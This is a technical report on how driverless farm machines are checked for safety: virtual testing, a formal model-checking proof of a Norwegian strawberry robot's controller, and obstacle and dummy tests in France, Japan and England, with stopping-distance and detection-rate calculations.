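A newer UN regulation takes the same approach worldwide. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted it on 24 June 2026, with requirements for validated virtual test environments. The regulation applies to passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and two light categories (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Neither the UN nor the EU rules cover tractors, so a tractor maker can use the method but cannot get approval under either set of rules.

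### Matching tests in Sweden

A Swedish project called EVIDENT tried to measure the gap between simulation and reality for cars. It ran from April 2022 to December 2024 with 8.9 million Swedish kronor in public funding, according to *Enabling Virtual Validation and Verification for ADAS and AD Features* from Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency. AstaZero, which runs a test track, coordinated the project. The partners equipped a Volvo XC90 with sensors and open-source control software, then ran matching physical and virtual tests for five use cases.

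Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad (2025), in *Challenges of Virtual Validation and Verification for Automotive Functions*, collected the lessons in a workshop and a survey at the end. They report 17 difficulties but give no single figure for the gap. The most serious difficulty for safety is that the simulated sensors were ideal, with no distortions and no missed obstacles. More realistic models would have needed details that suppliers keep secret, partly because they would reveal the sensors' weaknesses. A virtual test with ideal sensors can show whether the car brakes correctly for a pedestrian it has detected, but not whether it detects the pedestrian.

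Some of the other problems would weaken any comparison, however good the simulator. The simulated and real recordings used different time steps, and the partners found it hard to choose a common starting point. Sensor failures left gaps in the data, so only a much smaller set of test cases had complete results. The partners also ran each scenario too few times to draw statistically sound conclusions. Track time was scarce, and the rush led to poorly documented measurements. In Vinnova's summary, the project members mention a broken radar and a fully booked track, and say the partners had planned broader simulations before settling on five case studies.

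The participants also had no agreed way to decide when a simulation is good enough. One said the UN guidance doesn't specify how to derive meaningful measures and thresholds for a particular use. Only seven people took part in the workshop and ten in the survey, all from the same project, so their answers don't represent the whole industry. But the participants included people from carmakers, simulation companies and track operators who had just spent almost three years on the problem.

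The project members say they produced a method for analysing the gap and assessing credibility, but they evidently do not consider the matter settled. Vinnova's *EVIDENT 2* (2026) describes a follow-up project that runs until June 2028 and aims to develop credibility measures that regulators can accept.

A farm version would be harder still, because the Swedish partners worked with a mass-produced car and a test track that they could survey in detail. Off-road driving also lacks standardised evaluation indicators, according to the Austrian funding agency FFG's description of VIVALDI, a project on virtual validation of driverless military vehicles. The project is developing an accurate model of the contact between tyre and ground.

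### The case for virtual evidence and the case against it

The best argument for virtual tests is that some situations are too dangerous or too rare to test physically. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (Liu, 2026) gives examples from the road, such as a hidden pedestrian stepping out, a failed sensor or a slippery surface. On a farm, a test can't have a real child lie in front of a tractor, and few companies would repeatedly roll a tractor down a bank to find the angle at which it tips. Liu also accepts that a twin's practical value is limited by the accuracy of its models.

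Supporters also point out that a simulated field is available all year and that virtual runs are cheaper, although the saving depends on how much detail the test needs. *SimFusion* (2026) reports that simplified simulations of automated cars ran 1.8 to 4 times faster than detailed ones, but that the simplification could change a verdict from safe to unsafe or the reverse.

The main objection is that validating a twin in one field and one month is weak evidence that it will be accurate in the next, because rain changes the tractor's grip and the crop keeps growing. Simulating the weather does not automatically solve this. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that rain in a perception test, however controllable and repeatable, has to be checked against real rain. Someone therefore has to take measurements in real rain, so even testing meant to be possible in any season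 needs at least one season of field data first.

The objection is convincing for braking and for detecting people, which depend heavily on soil, crop and light. It is much weaker for message handling, because a wrongly decoded stop command is equally wrong in any season. Steering falls in between, because grip changes with conditions but geometry does not. An assessor could reasonably give virtual tests a lot of credit for software faults, but give them credit for braking only on the range of soils where the manufacturer has measured it. If the robot is then designed not to work outside that range, the twin's limits become part of the robot's operating domain.

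There is no public record of a farm machine certified mainly on virtual evidence. One may exist, since manufacturers rarely publish their safety files, but the known cases suggest that certification rests on other evidence. The Agreenculture robot, for example, has a certified safety function, a virtual fence that keeps every part of the robot and its tool inside a set boundary. Van Evert and colleagues explain that certification was possible because the robot uses its own base station for precise satellite positioning, processes the signals with proprietary software and encrypts the stored boundary files. They do not include the simulator that checks the robot's routes among these reasons.

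## A Norwegian farm robot whose safety controller was checked by formal proof

In *A Verification Methodology for Safety Assurance of RAS* (robots and autonomous systems), Adam, Anisi and Ribeiro (2025) used model checking on the safety controller of a field robot at NMBU, the Norwegian University of Life Sciences. The controller is the software that turns off dangerous parts and stops the robot when someone comes too close. Model checking covers every situation that can arise in a simplified model of the machine, while a simulation covers only those that engineers choose to run. It can therefore prove that the model never breaks a given rule.

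The robot is a Thorvald, which drives along rows of strawberries and shines UV-C light on them to suppress powdery mildew, a fungal disease. Farms already pay for this treatment, and Saga Robotics, which makes the Thorvald, has a fleet that treats strawberries in British polytunnels every week at night. The light harms human eyes, and the robot has no barrier to keep people away from its lamps.

### From a list of hazards to a required level of safety

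The work starts with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). Safety engineers and people who know the farm work go through the task step by step, ask what could go wrong and write down the consequences. They then rate each hazard for severity and likelihood, and use a risk matrix of the two ratings to see which hazards need attention first.

The NMBU group concentrated on hazard F-G5, in which the robot has reached the end of a row and is moving to the next one when a worker approaches from the side. The robot detects the worker only when they are less than 3.6 metres away, and it turns off the lamps too late. In the hazard table, the injury is rated as critical and its occurrence as probable.

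To put numbers on this hazard, *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* divides the surroundings into three zones: green (more than 7 metres from the robot), yellow (3 to 7 metres) and red (less than 3 metres). Adam and his co-authors modelled the person, the robot and the detector as three state machines, which are lists of possible states with rules for moving between them. At each tick of a shared clock, the person may come closer and the detector may notice. If it does, the robot pauses. A program called PRISM then calculated

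P = ? [ F (person in red zone ∧ robot changing rows ∧ ticks = t) ],

which is the probability that the model eventually (F) reaches a state in which the person is in the red zone, the robot is changing rows and t ticks have passed. The model counts every such state as an injury.

| Detector | Chance of detection in green zone | In yellow zone | Probability of injury | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
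| None, or broken | 0 | 0 | Above 0.1 | – |
| Normal | 0.4 | 0.7 | Above 0.01 | 10 times (SIL 1) |
| High performance | 0.99 | 0.99 | Lower still | 100 times (SIL 2) |

SIL stands for safety integrity level, a scale from 1 to 4. With each step up, the safety function may fail only a tenth as often when it is needed.

The researchers also varied how careful the person is. A determined visitor always steps closer, while someone who knows the risk moves from the yellow zone into the red zone with a probability of 0.3. Even with the more careful person, the risk stayed too high without a good detector, so training and warnings can't replace the detector. The researchers chose these probabilities for the model, so the reliability of the SIL figures depends on them.

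### How a model checker works

A simple model of the carrot robot from the beginning of this report could record only whether a person is near or far, whether the robot is driving or stopped, and whether its hoe is down or raised. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states. The rule is that the robot must never be stopped with its hoe down when a person is near.

The model checker begins with the robot driving, the hoe down and the person far away, and lists every state that the model can reach in one step. It repeats this from each new state until it finds no more. If the software stops the wheels before raising the hoe, the search will reach the forbidden state, and the checker will print the steps that led there (the person approaches, then the robot stops). Engineers call this printout a counterexample. They could fix the fault by changing the software to raise the hoe first, then run the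 search again. If the search ends without reaching the forbidden state, the rule holds for the whole model.

The search becomes harder as the model grows, because each additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. Thirty such variables allow more than a billion. A distance measured in metres has infinitely many possible values, which is one reason to sort distances into three zones. Such simplifications make the search possible, but the model then represents a person 3.1 metres away and one 6.9 metres away in the same way.

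PRISM attaches a probability to each step and calculates how likely an outcome is. Checking the safety controller instead required a yes or no answer to whether it always reacts in time.

### The controller and its five requirements

The robot's camera software sorts each person it detects by zone and as trained or untrained. Adam and colleagues set out what the robot must then do:

| Requirement | Person | Zone | Required response |
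|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Trained | Green | Sound an alarm |
| R2 | Untrained | Green | Sound an alarm and slow down |
| R3 | Trained | Yellow | Sound an alarm and slow down |
| R4 | Untrained | Yellow | Turn off the lamps and stop |
| R5 | Either | Red | Turn off the lamps and stop |

The robot's responses are graded because stopping for every distant worker wastes time and energy and may frustrate its owner.

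The researchers drew the controller in RoboChart, a graphical notation for robot software based on state machines. One part receives each detection and passes it to three others, which control the lamps, the speed and the alarm. RoboTool translates the drawing into tock-CSP, a mathematical notation that describes a system by the sequences of events it can produce. An event called "tock" marks the passing of one unit of time. The model checker FDR then does the search.

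### One hazard, from the table to the running robot

Suppose hazard F-G5 involves an untrained visitor who has come within 5 metres of the robot. R4 then applies, so the robot must turn off the lamps and stop. The researchers required every response within two time units of detection.

They wrote all five requirements as a second model, the specification, which can produce every permitted sequence of events and no others. The check is whether

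traces(controller) ⊆ traces(specification),

meaning that every sequence the controller can produce is also a permitted one. For the visitor, the sequence "detection, tock, lamps off, stop" is allowed, and so is "detection, stop, tock, tock, lamps off", because the order of the two actions doesn't matter. A sequence with three tocks before the lamps go off is forbidden. Including time is essential here. Without the tocks, a controller that never reacted to anything would pass, because it would never do anything forbidden.

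Adam and colleagues added the assumption that at least one time unit passes between detections. FDR finished within a few seconds and found no counterexample, so in the model the controller always meets all five requirements on time. The controller also passed checks that it can't get stuck in a state with no way forward and that it always responds to the same detection in the same way.

On the real robot, a small program called a monitor reads the robot's messages while the robot works and checks them against a requirement. This method is called runtime verification. To make a monitor, an engineer writes the requirement in FRET, a tool that accepts a restricted form of English. R4 might be written as "When an untrained person is in the yellow zone, the robot shall within 2 seconds satisfy lamps off and stopped." FRET translates the sentence into logic, and a second tool, Ogma, turns the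 logic into code for the robot. If the robot breaks the requirement, the monitor can halt it, raise an alert or put it into a safe state.

Generating the code automatically removes some opportunities for error. Perez, Mavridou and colleagues (2022), who developed this combination of tools with NASA's Ames Research Center, warn that monitors can be complex to write and that a faulty one endangers the whole mission. A monitor also checks only what the robot actually does. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) describes this limited coverage as a trade-off for precise information about the running system. Model checking and monitoring therefore complement each other well, but Adam and colleagues cite a literature review in which only 8% of the relevant papers combined them.

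A monitor of this kind reacts only after the robot has broken a rule. For R4, this means the visitor has already been in the yellow zone for longer than the deadline. Predictive monitors can raise the alarm earlier because they use a model of the robot to work out what could happen next. *Predictive Varanus* (2026) describes adding prediction to a monitor that could previously detect misbehaviour only after an invalid event. Adam and colleagues named prediction as future work in 2025, and the group's 2026 opinion piece in Science Norway lists it among the methods NMBU uses. The prediction still depends on the model, so if the model assumes firm soil, the monitor may underestimate the risk in mud.

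### Simulation, laboratory and polytunnel

After the proof, the group built the controller and tested it in Gazebo, the simulator that Naïo first used for Oz, with added programs to connect it to the virtual robot. In the laboratory, the group then tested the detector, an image-recognition program called YOLO that uses images from a depth camera. The detector classified 94% of the test images correctly, above the required 70%.

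The researchers then tested the robot outdoors before taking it into a polytunnel for a simulated UV-C treatment. The method's final test is an acceptance test of the finished machine at the site where it will work. After that, engineers are supposed to record near misses and unexpected situations during daily operation and use them to correct the models and requirements.

Adam and colleagues report no faults from any of these stages. They don't give the number of runs, the distances at which the robot detected people or its stopping distances. The controller may have worked perfectly, or the tests may have been too short or easy to reveal faults, and readers can't tell which. They say that the method helps to identify design problems early, but they don't describe any that it identified. The Oz study is much more useful in this respect because it lists the faults found.

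A related NMBU project on a grass-mowing Thorvald that slows down or stops for people has the same gap. In *Safe navigation for agricultural robots*, Kolås reports that tests in simulation and in real surroundings showed the robot had become significantly safer, but gives no figures. In Forskning.no's *Selvkjørende roboter kan revolusjonere landbruket* (2026), an article financed by NMBU, Adam says that people must be able to explain, check and improve the safety of such systems. Outsiders could check the robot's safety only if the group published its test records.

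### A worker crouching among the strawberries

The proof covers only what the controller does after it receives a detection. If the camera misses a worker crouching to pick up a tool at the end of a row, the controller receives no detection and has no deadline to meet. It carries on with the lamps lit, and the specification allows every event it produces, so the worker can be injured even though the proof is correct.

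The monitor gives no warning either if it relies on the same camera, because its rule applies only when the software has detected someone.

An assumption in the earlier risk model fails. The model assumes that the sensors can detect people more than 7 metres away, and it gives the detector a fixed chance of doing so in each zone, whether the person is standing, kneeling or lying down. If the detector finds 95% of standing people but only 40% of crouching ones, and one person in five is crouching, it finds 84% overall, which is well above the 70% threshold even though it misses most of the crouching people.

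A second look may not help much, because a worker hidden by leaves at 7 metres is probably still hidden at 5.

The laboratory figure of 94% can't be used directly in the risk model, because it is the share of images that the software classified correctly, and the model requires the chance of detecting a person at a given distance. The 70% threshold matches the normal detector's performance in the yellow zone, which corresponds to SIL 1 in the model. The assumed figure for SIL 2 is 99%. Adam and colleagues also don't describe the light in the test images, which is important because the treatment takes place at night.

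Classification errors are dangerous too. If the software mistakes an untrained visitor in the yellow zone for a trained worker, the controller again follows its specification and applies R3 instead of R4, so the robot slows down but leaves the lamps on.

### Timing, braking and the requirements themselves

The deadline is two time units, but Adam and colleagues don't say how long a unit is in seconds. If a person and the robot approach each other at speeds v_p and v_r, and the detector first notices the person at distance D, the robot has

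t = (D − 3 m) / (v_p + v_r)

to turn off the lamps before the person reaches the red zone. Take a visitor walking at 1.4 metres per second and a robot moving at 0.6. If the robot detects the visitor at 7 metres, it has 2 seconds. At 3.6 metres, the distance in hazard F-G5, it has 0.3 seconds. With time units of a tenth of a second, the controller needs at most 0.2 seconds, which leaves 0.1 for the camera and the lamps. With units of one second, the controller could use up the full 2 seconds even when it detects the visitor at 7 metres. FDR would report success in both cases.

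The proof doesn't cover braking. The last event in the model is the command to stop, so the robot still meets the requirement if it slides on wet ground or if a stuck relay keeps a lamp on. Turning off the lamps removes the UV-C hazard even if the robot is still rolling, but it doesn't prevent a collision. A monitor could cover part of what the proof leaves out by checking the measured wheel speed and lamp current instead of the commands.

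The risk model and the controller also seem to differ. In the risk model, the robot pauses whenever it detects someone in the green or yellow zone, and the tenfold and hundredfold reductions in risk depend on that. For a trained worker in the yellow zone, the finished controller only sounds an alarm and slows the robot down. It turns off the lamps only when the worker enters the red zone, which already counts as an injury in the risk model if the zones have the same boundaries in both models. The SIL figures therefore don't apply to this controller without a new calculation. Trained workers may well keep their distance or wear eye protection, but someone has to check that assumption too.

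The engineers can't find this kind of problem with a model checker if they use it only to compare the controller with the five requirements. The proof is verification, and they need validation to determine whether the requirements protect people.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) applies the same kind of proof, using RoboChart, tock-CSP and FDR, to a robot that inspects nuclear sites. The robot's sensor measures the hazard, radiation, directly, and its software sorts the readings into green, amber and red. If the dose passes a critical threshold, the robot halts and waits for someone to retrieve it. The strawberry robot first has to recognise a person in a picture, which is much less certain than reading a radiation sensor. The proof is therefore stronger evidence of safety for the nuclear robot, provided that its sensor works.

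Engineers can also monitor the assumptions behind a proof. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) describes a simulated service robot with a monitor that checks whether the designers' assumptions about its surroundings still hold. On the Thorvald, a similar monitor could stop the robot if detections arrived too quickly, the camera stopped sending pictures or the tunnel became darker than in the tests. It couldn't check that nobody was crouching behind the plants, because that would require the same detector whose reliability is in doubt.

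The detection rate therefore has to come from physical tests with people or dummies in different postures, at known distances and in the light the robot will work in. ARRNet's *HRI* (2025), a procedure from a British network on farm-robot regulation, measures detection rates before any stopping test. With such measurements for crouching people, the NMBU group could replace the assumed values in its risk model and recalculate the probability of injury.

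## Physical tests with obstacles and dummies in France, Japan and England

Researchers in France, Japan and England have written procedures for testing whether a driverless farm machine detects something in its path and stops. Testers put an obstacle or a dummy in front of the real machine and record what happens. The machine uses its own sensors, software and brakes, so the test can reveal faults that the Norwegian proof could not, such as failing to detect a person or sliding a long way after the command to stop. All three procedures refer to the international standard ISO 18497.

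### What ISO 18497 fixes and what it leaves open

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the current edition of the standard in July 2024. Its four parts replace a single document from 2018. Part 1 of ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024) sets out the vocabulary and general design principles, Part 2 covers obstacle protection, and Part 4 covers verification and validation. Part 3 covers the zones where a machine may work on its own, according to CEN (2024), the European standards body. The standard doesn't apply to forestry or to driving on public roads.

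Obstacle protection relies on two zones around the machine. An obstacle in the outer warning zone must trigger an alarm, and one in the inner hazard zone must make the machine stop. The earlier edition, ISO's *Tracteurs et matériels agricoles* (2018) in its French version, defines the hazard zone as the part of the warning zone where the moving machine or its tool could injure someone. If the carrot robot's hazard zone reached 1 metre ahead and its warning zone 4 metres, a worker 3 metres ahead would hear the alarm, and the robot would begin to stop once the worker was within 1 metre.

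Testers can check both reactions with a standard obstacle, a wide cylinder with a narrow one on top. *Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture* (Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2025) explains that it is meant to represent a seated person. A drawing in the Japanese procedure, NARO's *Autonomous Agri-machinery Test (tractors)* (2021), gives diameters of 38 and 14 centimetres and heights of 53 and 27 centimetres. The French version is matt olive-green PVC, according to *Tests to evaluate agricultural technologies with embedded AI via AgrifoodTEF* (Sanchez Vargas and Berducat, 2023).

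The main text of the 2018 edition specified this obstacle and included the check of minimum detection performance. The 2024 edition moved test objects and examples of test procedures to informative annexes, which manufacturers don't have to follow. Its recommendations for the two zones and its guidance on detection performance are also in informative annexes.

The main text still requires designers to prevent missed and late detections, wrong classifications and errors in locating an obstacle. ISO names five ways of verifying such requirements (inspection, measurement, physical tests, simulation and analysis) and lists the minimum methods for each requirement. Validation then includes judging whether the chosen tests and simulations were appropriate. However, the principles apply only to hazards that the risk assessment finds significant, so a careless assessment can leave a danger out of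 all the later steps.

ISO kept the standard general because it considers farm machines and their functions too varied for one set of detailed rules. It expects separate standards for particular kinds of machine to add the details. This is sensible, because a hazard zone that suits the carrot robot would be useless for a tractor with a 48-metre sprayer. But until those standards exist, two makers of similar robots can choose different hazard zones and obstacles and both say they followed ISO 18497.

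Part 2 of the ISO standard warns that no sensing technology works perfectly in all conditions. It lists 18 typical reasons why a machine may detect a person late or not at all, including tall crops, dust, glare, uneven ground, dirt on the sensor, holes in the ground and a processor that is busy with another program. Manufacturers could use the list as a checklist when they plan their own tests.

### The four French safety tests

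INRAE, the French national institute for agricultural and environmental research, developed four safety tests with French robot makers. It calls them ARPA (Agricultural Robot Performance Assessment). INRAE runs three of them at Montoldre, about two hours from Lyon, and manufacturers can book them through AgrifoodTEF, a European network of test sites.

In ARPA 1, the robot drives towards the standard obstacle, which is placed first straight ahead and then further to the side. The robot has to give an audible or visible alarm when the obstacle enters the warning zone, then stop without touching it. A laser tracker measures the robot's movement. The test takes about three days, according to AgrifoodTEF's *ARPA 1*, and Part 4 of ISO 18497 includes the procedure among its examples.

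ARPA 2 takes place in a fog and rain chamber in Clermont-Ferrand. The robot stands still while the testers place the obstacle at the edge of the hazard zone and then at the edge of the warning zone. Before each series, they run the fog or rain without an obstacle to check whether the weather alone causes false alarms. AgrifoodTEF therefore reports false alarms as well as missed detections, which is important because a farmer whose robot stops in every shower will want to make it less sensitive. Since the robot doesn't move, the test can't measure how much further it would slide on wet ground.

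AgrifoodTEF's *ARPA 3* tests whether a robot stays in its working area. The area is shaped like a whale, with sharp and blunt corners, and its size depends on the size of the robot. The boundary may be physical or virtual. In two of the three tests, the robot follows paths inside the area. In the third, the testers give it a path that crosses the boundary, and it must enter a safe state if it breaches the boundary.

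The edge-crossing test is the most useful of the three for safety because the robot's route is deliberately wrong and only the protective function can stop it. But that function also relies on the robot's measured position, so a robot that passes in an open field with good satellite reception could still drive out of a Greek vineyard where metal frames disturb the signal.

ARPA 4 uses a heated dummy of a child, which the protocol treats as the worst case. The dummy follows a standard for testing the safety systems of road vehicles. Testers place it in a field or between orchard rows, either standing, lying along the robot's direction of travel or lying across it. The robot and its tool must stop before touching the dummy. In the version described in AgrifoodTEF's *ARPA 4*, the robot drives through artificial crop rows, and the test takes about five days.

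A child lying across the path presents the full length of the body to the sensors, while one lying along it presents only the feet or the head. Both positions are so low that a laser scanner mounted at knee height can miss the child, even if it reliably detects the standard obstacle.

### The Japanese tests for tractors and rice transplanters

NARO, Japan's national agricultural research organisation, began testing robotic machines in 2018, the year full commercial use of supervised robot tractors started. The tests cover machines that work without a driver on board but with a supervisor in or near the field. In *Risk Analysis, Safety Assurance Requirements, and Safety Evaluation Test*, Konya and Kikuchi (2024) describe the test criteria as minimum requirements, based mainly on a Japanese government guideline and the 2018 edition of ISO 18497.

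Before these tests existed, researchers watched robot tractors, rice transplanters and combine harvesters at work and noted what went wrong. A tractor with a steering fault almost left its field while turning. When two combines worked together, the second set off too soon. Observers at the edge of the field found it hard to tell whether a machine was driving itself, because the tractors showed only a blue light and the combines' lamp was not visible from the left. People also walked along the farm roads beside the fields.

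Several of NARO's tests match these observations. The supervisor must be able to recognise the tractor's state easily and stop the tractor by remote control, and the tractor must stop by itself if the remote control link fails.

In the detection test, the tractor drives at its highest permitted speed on a flat, paved surface. The testers place the standard obstacle in front of it, then behind it for a second test in reverse. They put the obstacle on the tractor's centre line and in line with its outermost edges, including the attached implement. The tractor passes if it gives a warning when the obstacle enters the warning zone and if both tractor and implement stop without contact when the obstacle enters the hazard zone. Including the implement is a strength of the test, because a wide implement can hit someone the tractor would miss.

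NARO defines the zones by the danger in them and gives no distances. It also doesn't specify the lighting or how many times to repeat a run. In a separate test, the tractor has to complete a whole job with its implement in a field of at least 50 by 20 metres without leaving the working area. (This is 10 ares, which the English translation mistakenly gives as 10 acres.) This is the only tractor test that has to take place in a field, and it doesn't involve an obstacle.

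Rice transplanters have a different compulsory test, because low earth banks surround paddy fields. In NARO's *Autonomous Agri-machinery Test (rice transplanters)* (2021), the machine drives forwards and then backwards onto an artificial bank 30 centimetres high, with sides that slope at 45 degrees, and has to stop while crossing. A transplanter can pass without detecting anyone, because the detection test is optional.

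Konya and Kikuchi judged the risk of hitting outsiders in a paddy field to be low, which may explain this choice. That is reasonable for the middle of a flooded field, but they also found that workers could fall or come into contact with the machine while supplying seedlings or adjusting it. The transplanter therefore needs to detect people at the edge of the field, where its operator is likely to be standing.

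They also acknowledge that current robotic machinery doesn't deal effectively with rollovers and falls, which often kill people. None of the NARO tests takes place on a slope.

### The English stopping test

The English procedure comes from ARRNet, a British network hosted by the University of Lincoln that also wrote the detection test for farm robots. ARRNet's *Safety* (September 2025) covers robots that take up less than 2 square metres and work in places such as polytunnels and drilled fields. A robot first has to pass two detection tests, one off-line and one live. In the live test, a person stands or walks in front of the stationary robot and may carry something or be partly hidden.

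The robot then drives along a straight path 10 to 20 metres long and 2 to 4 metres wide, usually at 0.5 to 1 metre per second. Each run has one obstacle, which may be a standing dummy 1.6 to 1.8 metres tall, a trolley about a metre high or a cardboard box. Some obstacles stay still, and others move sideways at up to 1 metre per second. Testers repeat each trial at least five times. They measure how the robot stops and, if it can steer around obstacles, how much room it leaves.

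| What the testers measure | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Detection | In at least 95% of trials |
| Time from detection to a control action | At most 0.5 seconds |
| Distance from the obstacle after stopping, or when passing it | At least 300 millimetres |
| Stopping position | Within 50 millimetres of the calculated point |
| Collisions | None |

The pass marks are public and specific, which is useful because anyone can examine them. The reaction time limit is less strict than it looks because the time is measured from when the robot detects the obstacle, so a robot that detects a dummy very late can still react within the required 0.5 seconds. Such a robot should fail the clearance requirement, but only if the obstacle appears close enough for late detection to matter. A moving dummy enters the path five seconds before the robot arrives, which gives a robot travelling at 1 metre per second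 about 5 metres of warning. A person stepping out from between two rows 1 metre ahead would be a much harder test.

The ban on collisions also effectively raises the detection requirement for stationary obstacles to close to 100%. A robot that completely misses a stationary dummy in its path will hit it and fail, even if it detected the dummy in 95% of the other runs.

ARRNet's source for the 300-millimetre clearance is a 2021 study of how to stop a robotic vehicle at a set distance with an infrared sensor. The study doesn't establish how much room keeps a person safe. A worker who is startled by the robot and stumbles forward could easily cover that distance.

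### How each test represents a person

| Test | Stand-in for a person | Posture | Does it move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA 1 | Standard obstacle | Seated | No |
| ARPA 4 | Heated child dummy | Standing, lying along the path, lying across it | No |
| NARO, tractors | Standard obstacle | Seated | No |
| ARRNet, stopping test | Adult-sized dummy | Standing | In some runs |

Piovaccari and colleagues point out that the Japanese procedure treats detecting a person and detecting an obstacle as the same task, while the French one tests them separately. An advantage of the Japanese approach is that a machine that stops for any solid object doesn't have to recognise a person first, so unusual clothing or a strange posture matters less.

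Whether the standard obstacle is a fair test depends on the sensor. A laser scanner can detect a plastic cylinder much as it detects a seated person. A camera program trained on pictures of people may ignore the cylinder, even though it would recognise a real worker. A thermal camera may also miss it, because unheated PVC soon reaches the temperature of its surroundings. The olive-green colour makes the test harder for ordinary cameras, which is probably good, because farm workers also wear green.

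The heated dummy is a realistic stand-in for a person in thermal camera tests on cool days. In a field at 35°C, however, a real person is almost the same temperature as the background, which ISO lists as a reason for missed detections. Passing the test in cool weather is therefore weak evidence that a robot will detect people during a heatwave.

The French tests are the strongest of the three because they use both the standard obstacle and the child dummy. None of the stopping tests uses a kneeling dummy, although KAN asks for one, and the seated obstacle is only a partial substitute. ARRNet's stopping test leaves out the most, because its dummy is always an upright adult. A strawberry robot could pass it and still run over a crouching picker. Adding a child dummy and a lying position would cost little, since the test could use the same path and measuring equipment.

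### What five successful runs prove

The calculation for Oz's repeated runs also works for detection rates. If a robot detects the dummy in all of n independent runs, the lowest true detection rate p that is compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

pⁿ = 0.05.

For five runs, p is only 0.55, so the robot may miss the dummy almost every second time in the long run.

| Runs without a miss | Detection rate shown, at 95% confidence |
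|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

To show that a robot meets ARRNet's 95% requirement, testers need 59 runs without a miss. If the robot misses once, they need 93 runs in total.

A good robot can also fail a five-run test, because a single miss lowers its detection rate to 80%, which is too low to pass. A robot that detects the dummy 95% of the time would fail 23% of such tests, while one that detects it 80% of the time would pass 33% of them.

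A laboratory normally uses more than one set-up and can pool the runs. With 12 combinations of obstacle and position, five runs of each make 60 runs. If the robot detects the obstacle in all 60, the laboratory can claim an average detection rate of at least 95% over those combinations. It can't make the same claim for the most difficult combination, because it has only five runs of it.

A detection rate of 95% is not high for a machine that works among people. If someone is in the carrot robot's path once a day on 200 working days a year, the robot would miss ten people a year at that rate, and one every five years at 99.9%. Some of them would step aside in time, but a child lying on the ground would not.

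Physical tests can't easily show a rate of 99.9%. At five minutes per run, testing one posture in one kind of light takes about five hours for 59 runs and 250 hours, or more than six working weeks, for 3,000. A three-day test like ARPA 1 could perhaps fit in 300 runs if the testers did nothing else.

Testing detection separately from driving, as ARRNet's preliminary tests allow, saves time because a stationary robot can be shown many people in an hour. But 3,000 pictures of the same dummy on the same afternoon aren't 3,000 independent trials, because low sun that hides the dummy in one picture probably hides it in the next. The number of different people, places and days matters more than the number of pictures.

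### Stopping on dry ground and on wet soil

A robot that detects an obstacle still needs room to stop. On level ground, the distance at which it has to notice the obstacle is at least

S = v·t + v² / (2μg) + c,

where v·t is the distance travelled during the reaction time t, the middle term is the braking distance from the earlier formula without a slope, and c is the required clearance. With ARRNet's limits of 0.5 seconds and 300 millimetres, the distances are as follows:

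| Speed | Friction | Reaction | Braking | Clearance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s (3.6 km/h) | 0.6 | 0.50 m | 0.08 m | 0.30 m | 0.9 m |
| 1 m/s (3.6 km/h) | 0.3 | 0.50 m | 0.17 m | 0.30 m | 1.0 m |
| 12 km/h | 0.6 | 1.67 m | 0.94 m | 0.30 m | 2.9 m |
| 12 km/h | 0.3 | 1.67 m | 1.89 m | 0.30 m | 3.9 m |

At 1 metre per second, the ground has little effect on stopping distance. Halving the friction adds less than 10 centimetres, and the reaction time accounts for more than half of the total distance. Because ARRNet's test is for slow robots, its choice of firm, dry ground is only a small weakness for assessing braking. A developer who wants such a robot to stop sooner would do better to improve the software before the brakes.

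For a tractor at 12 km/h, the same change in friction adds almost a metre to the stopping distance. Suppose its maker sets a hazard zone of 3 metres and tests it on dry paving in a NARO-style test. The tractor reacts in 0.5 seconds, stops after 2.6 metres in total and passes with almost 40 centimetres to spare. On wet soil with a friction coefficient of 0.3, it would need about 3.6 metres. Even with its sensors and software working exactly as in the test, it would hit the obstacle at about 6.5 km/h.

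The maker could extend the hazard zone to 4 metres, or keep it at 3 metres and restore the 30-centimetre clearance by limiting the speed to 10 km/h on wet ground. A few extra braking runs on wet soil, without a dummy, would reveal the problem.

### Repeatable conditions and real fields

ARRNet's test ground must be paving, gravel or grass that is firm and dry, with a friction coefficient between 0.6 and 1.0. The temperature must be between 10 and 30°C. For robots that use cameras, the light must be between 100 and 1,000 lux. A well-lit office has about 500 lux, and direct sunlight around 100,000.

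The procedure's light limits are odd for an outdoor test site. If testers follow them strictly, they have to work in deep shade, near dusk or under very dark clouds. A pass therefore doesn't show how a robot would perform in a field at noon, with a hundred times as much light and hard shadows. The lower limit also rules out testing in the dark, although the Thorvald works among strawberries at night. The limits come from a standard for service robots, and ARRNet could replace them with a wider range without changing the rest of the test.

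Three of the French tests take place outdoors at Montoldre, which makes them closer to real conditions. But AgrifoodTEF warns that soil and weather may restrict testing there in winter, when the ground is likely to be most slippery.

The people who write these protocols have good reasons to prefer controlled conditions. INRAE's *Study of standards and procedures* argues that there are no clear common rules for bringing autonomous farm vehicles to market safely. Tests that different laboratories can repeat would hold every manufacturer to the same rules and ensure fair competition. ARRNet also tells testers to keep conditions consistent so they can compare results.

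If a robot fails a test and then passes after a software update, its developer also needs to know whether the update or drier soil made the difference. A robot that fails in one country shouldn't be able to pass in another just because the weather is better.

This is a convincing case for repeatable conditions, but repeatable conditions can also be difficult. ARPA 2 produces the same fog and rain repeatedly. Test sites could similarly test braking on a wetted surface with known friction, and cameras with a strong lamp placed low behind the dummy.

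Another option is to test in whatever conditions occur that day and measure them. COVR's *Test Mobile Platform to Maintain a Separation Distance*, a protocol from a European robot safety project, covers open fields, vineyards and orchards. Its equipment includes a light meter, a rain gauge and a dust-measuring device. Conditions differ between test days, so the results are harder to compare, but the manufacturer knows which conditions they apply to. It can use those conditions as the robot's operating domain and test again to extend it.

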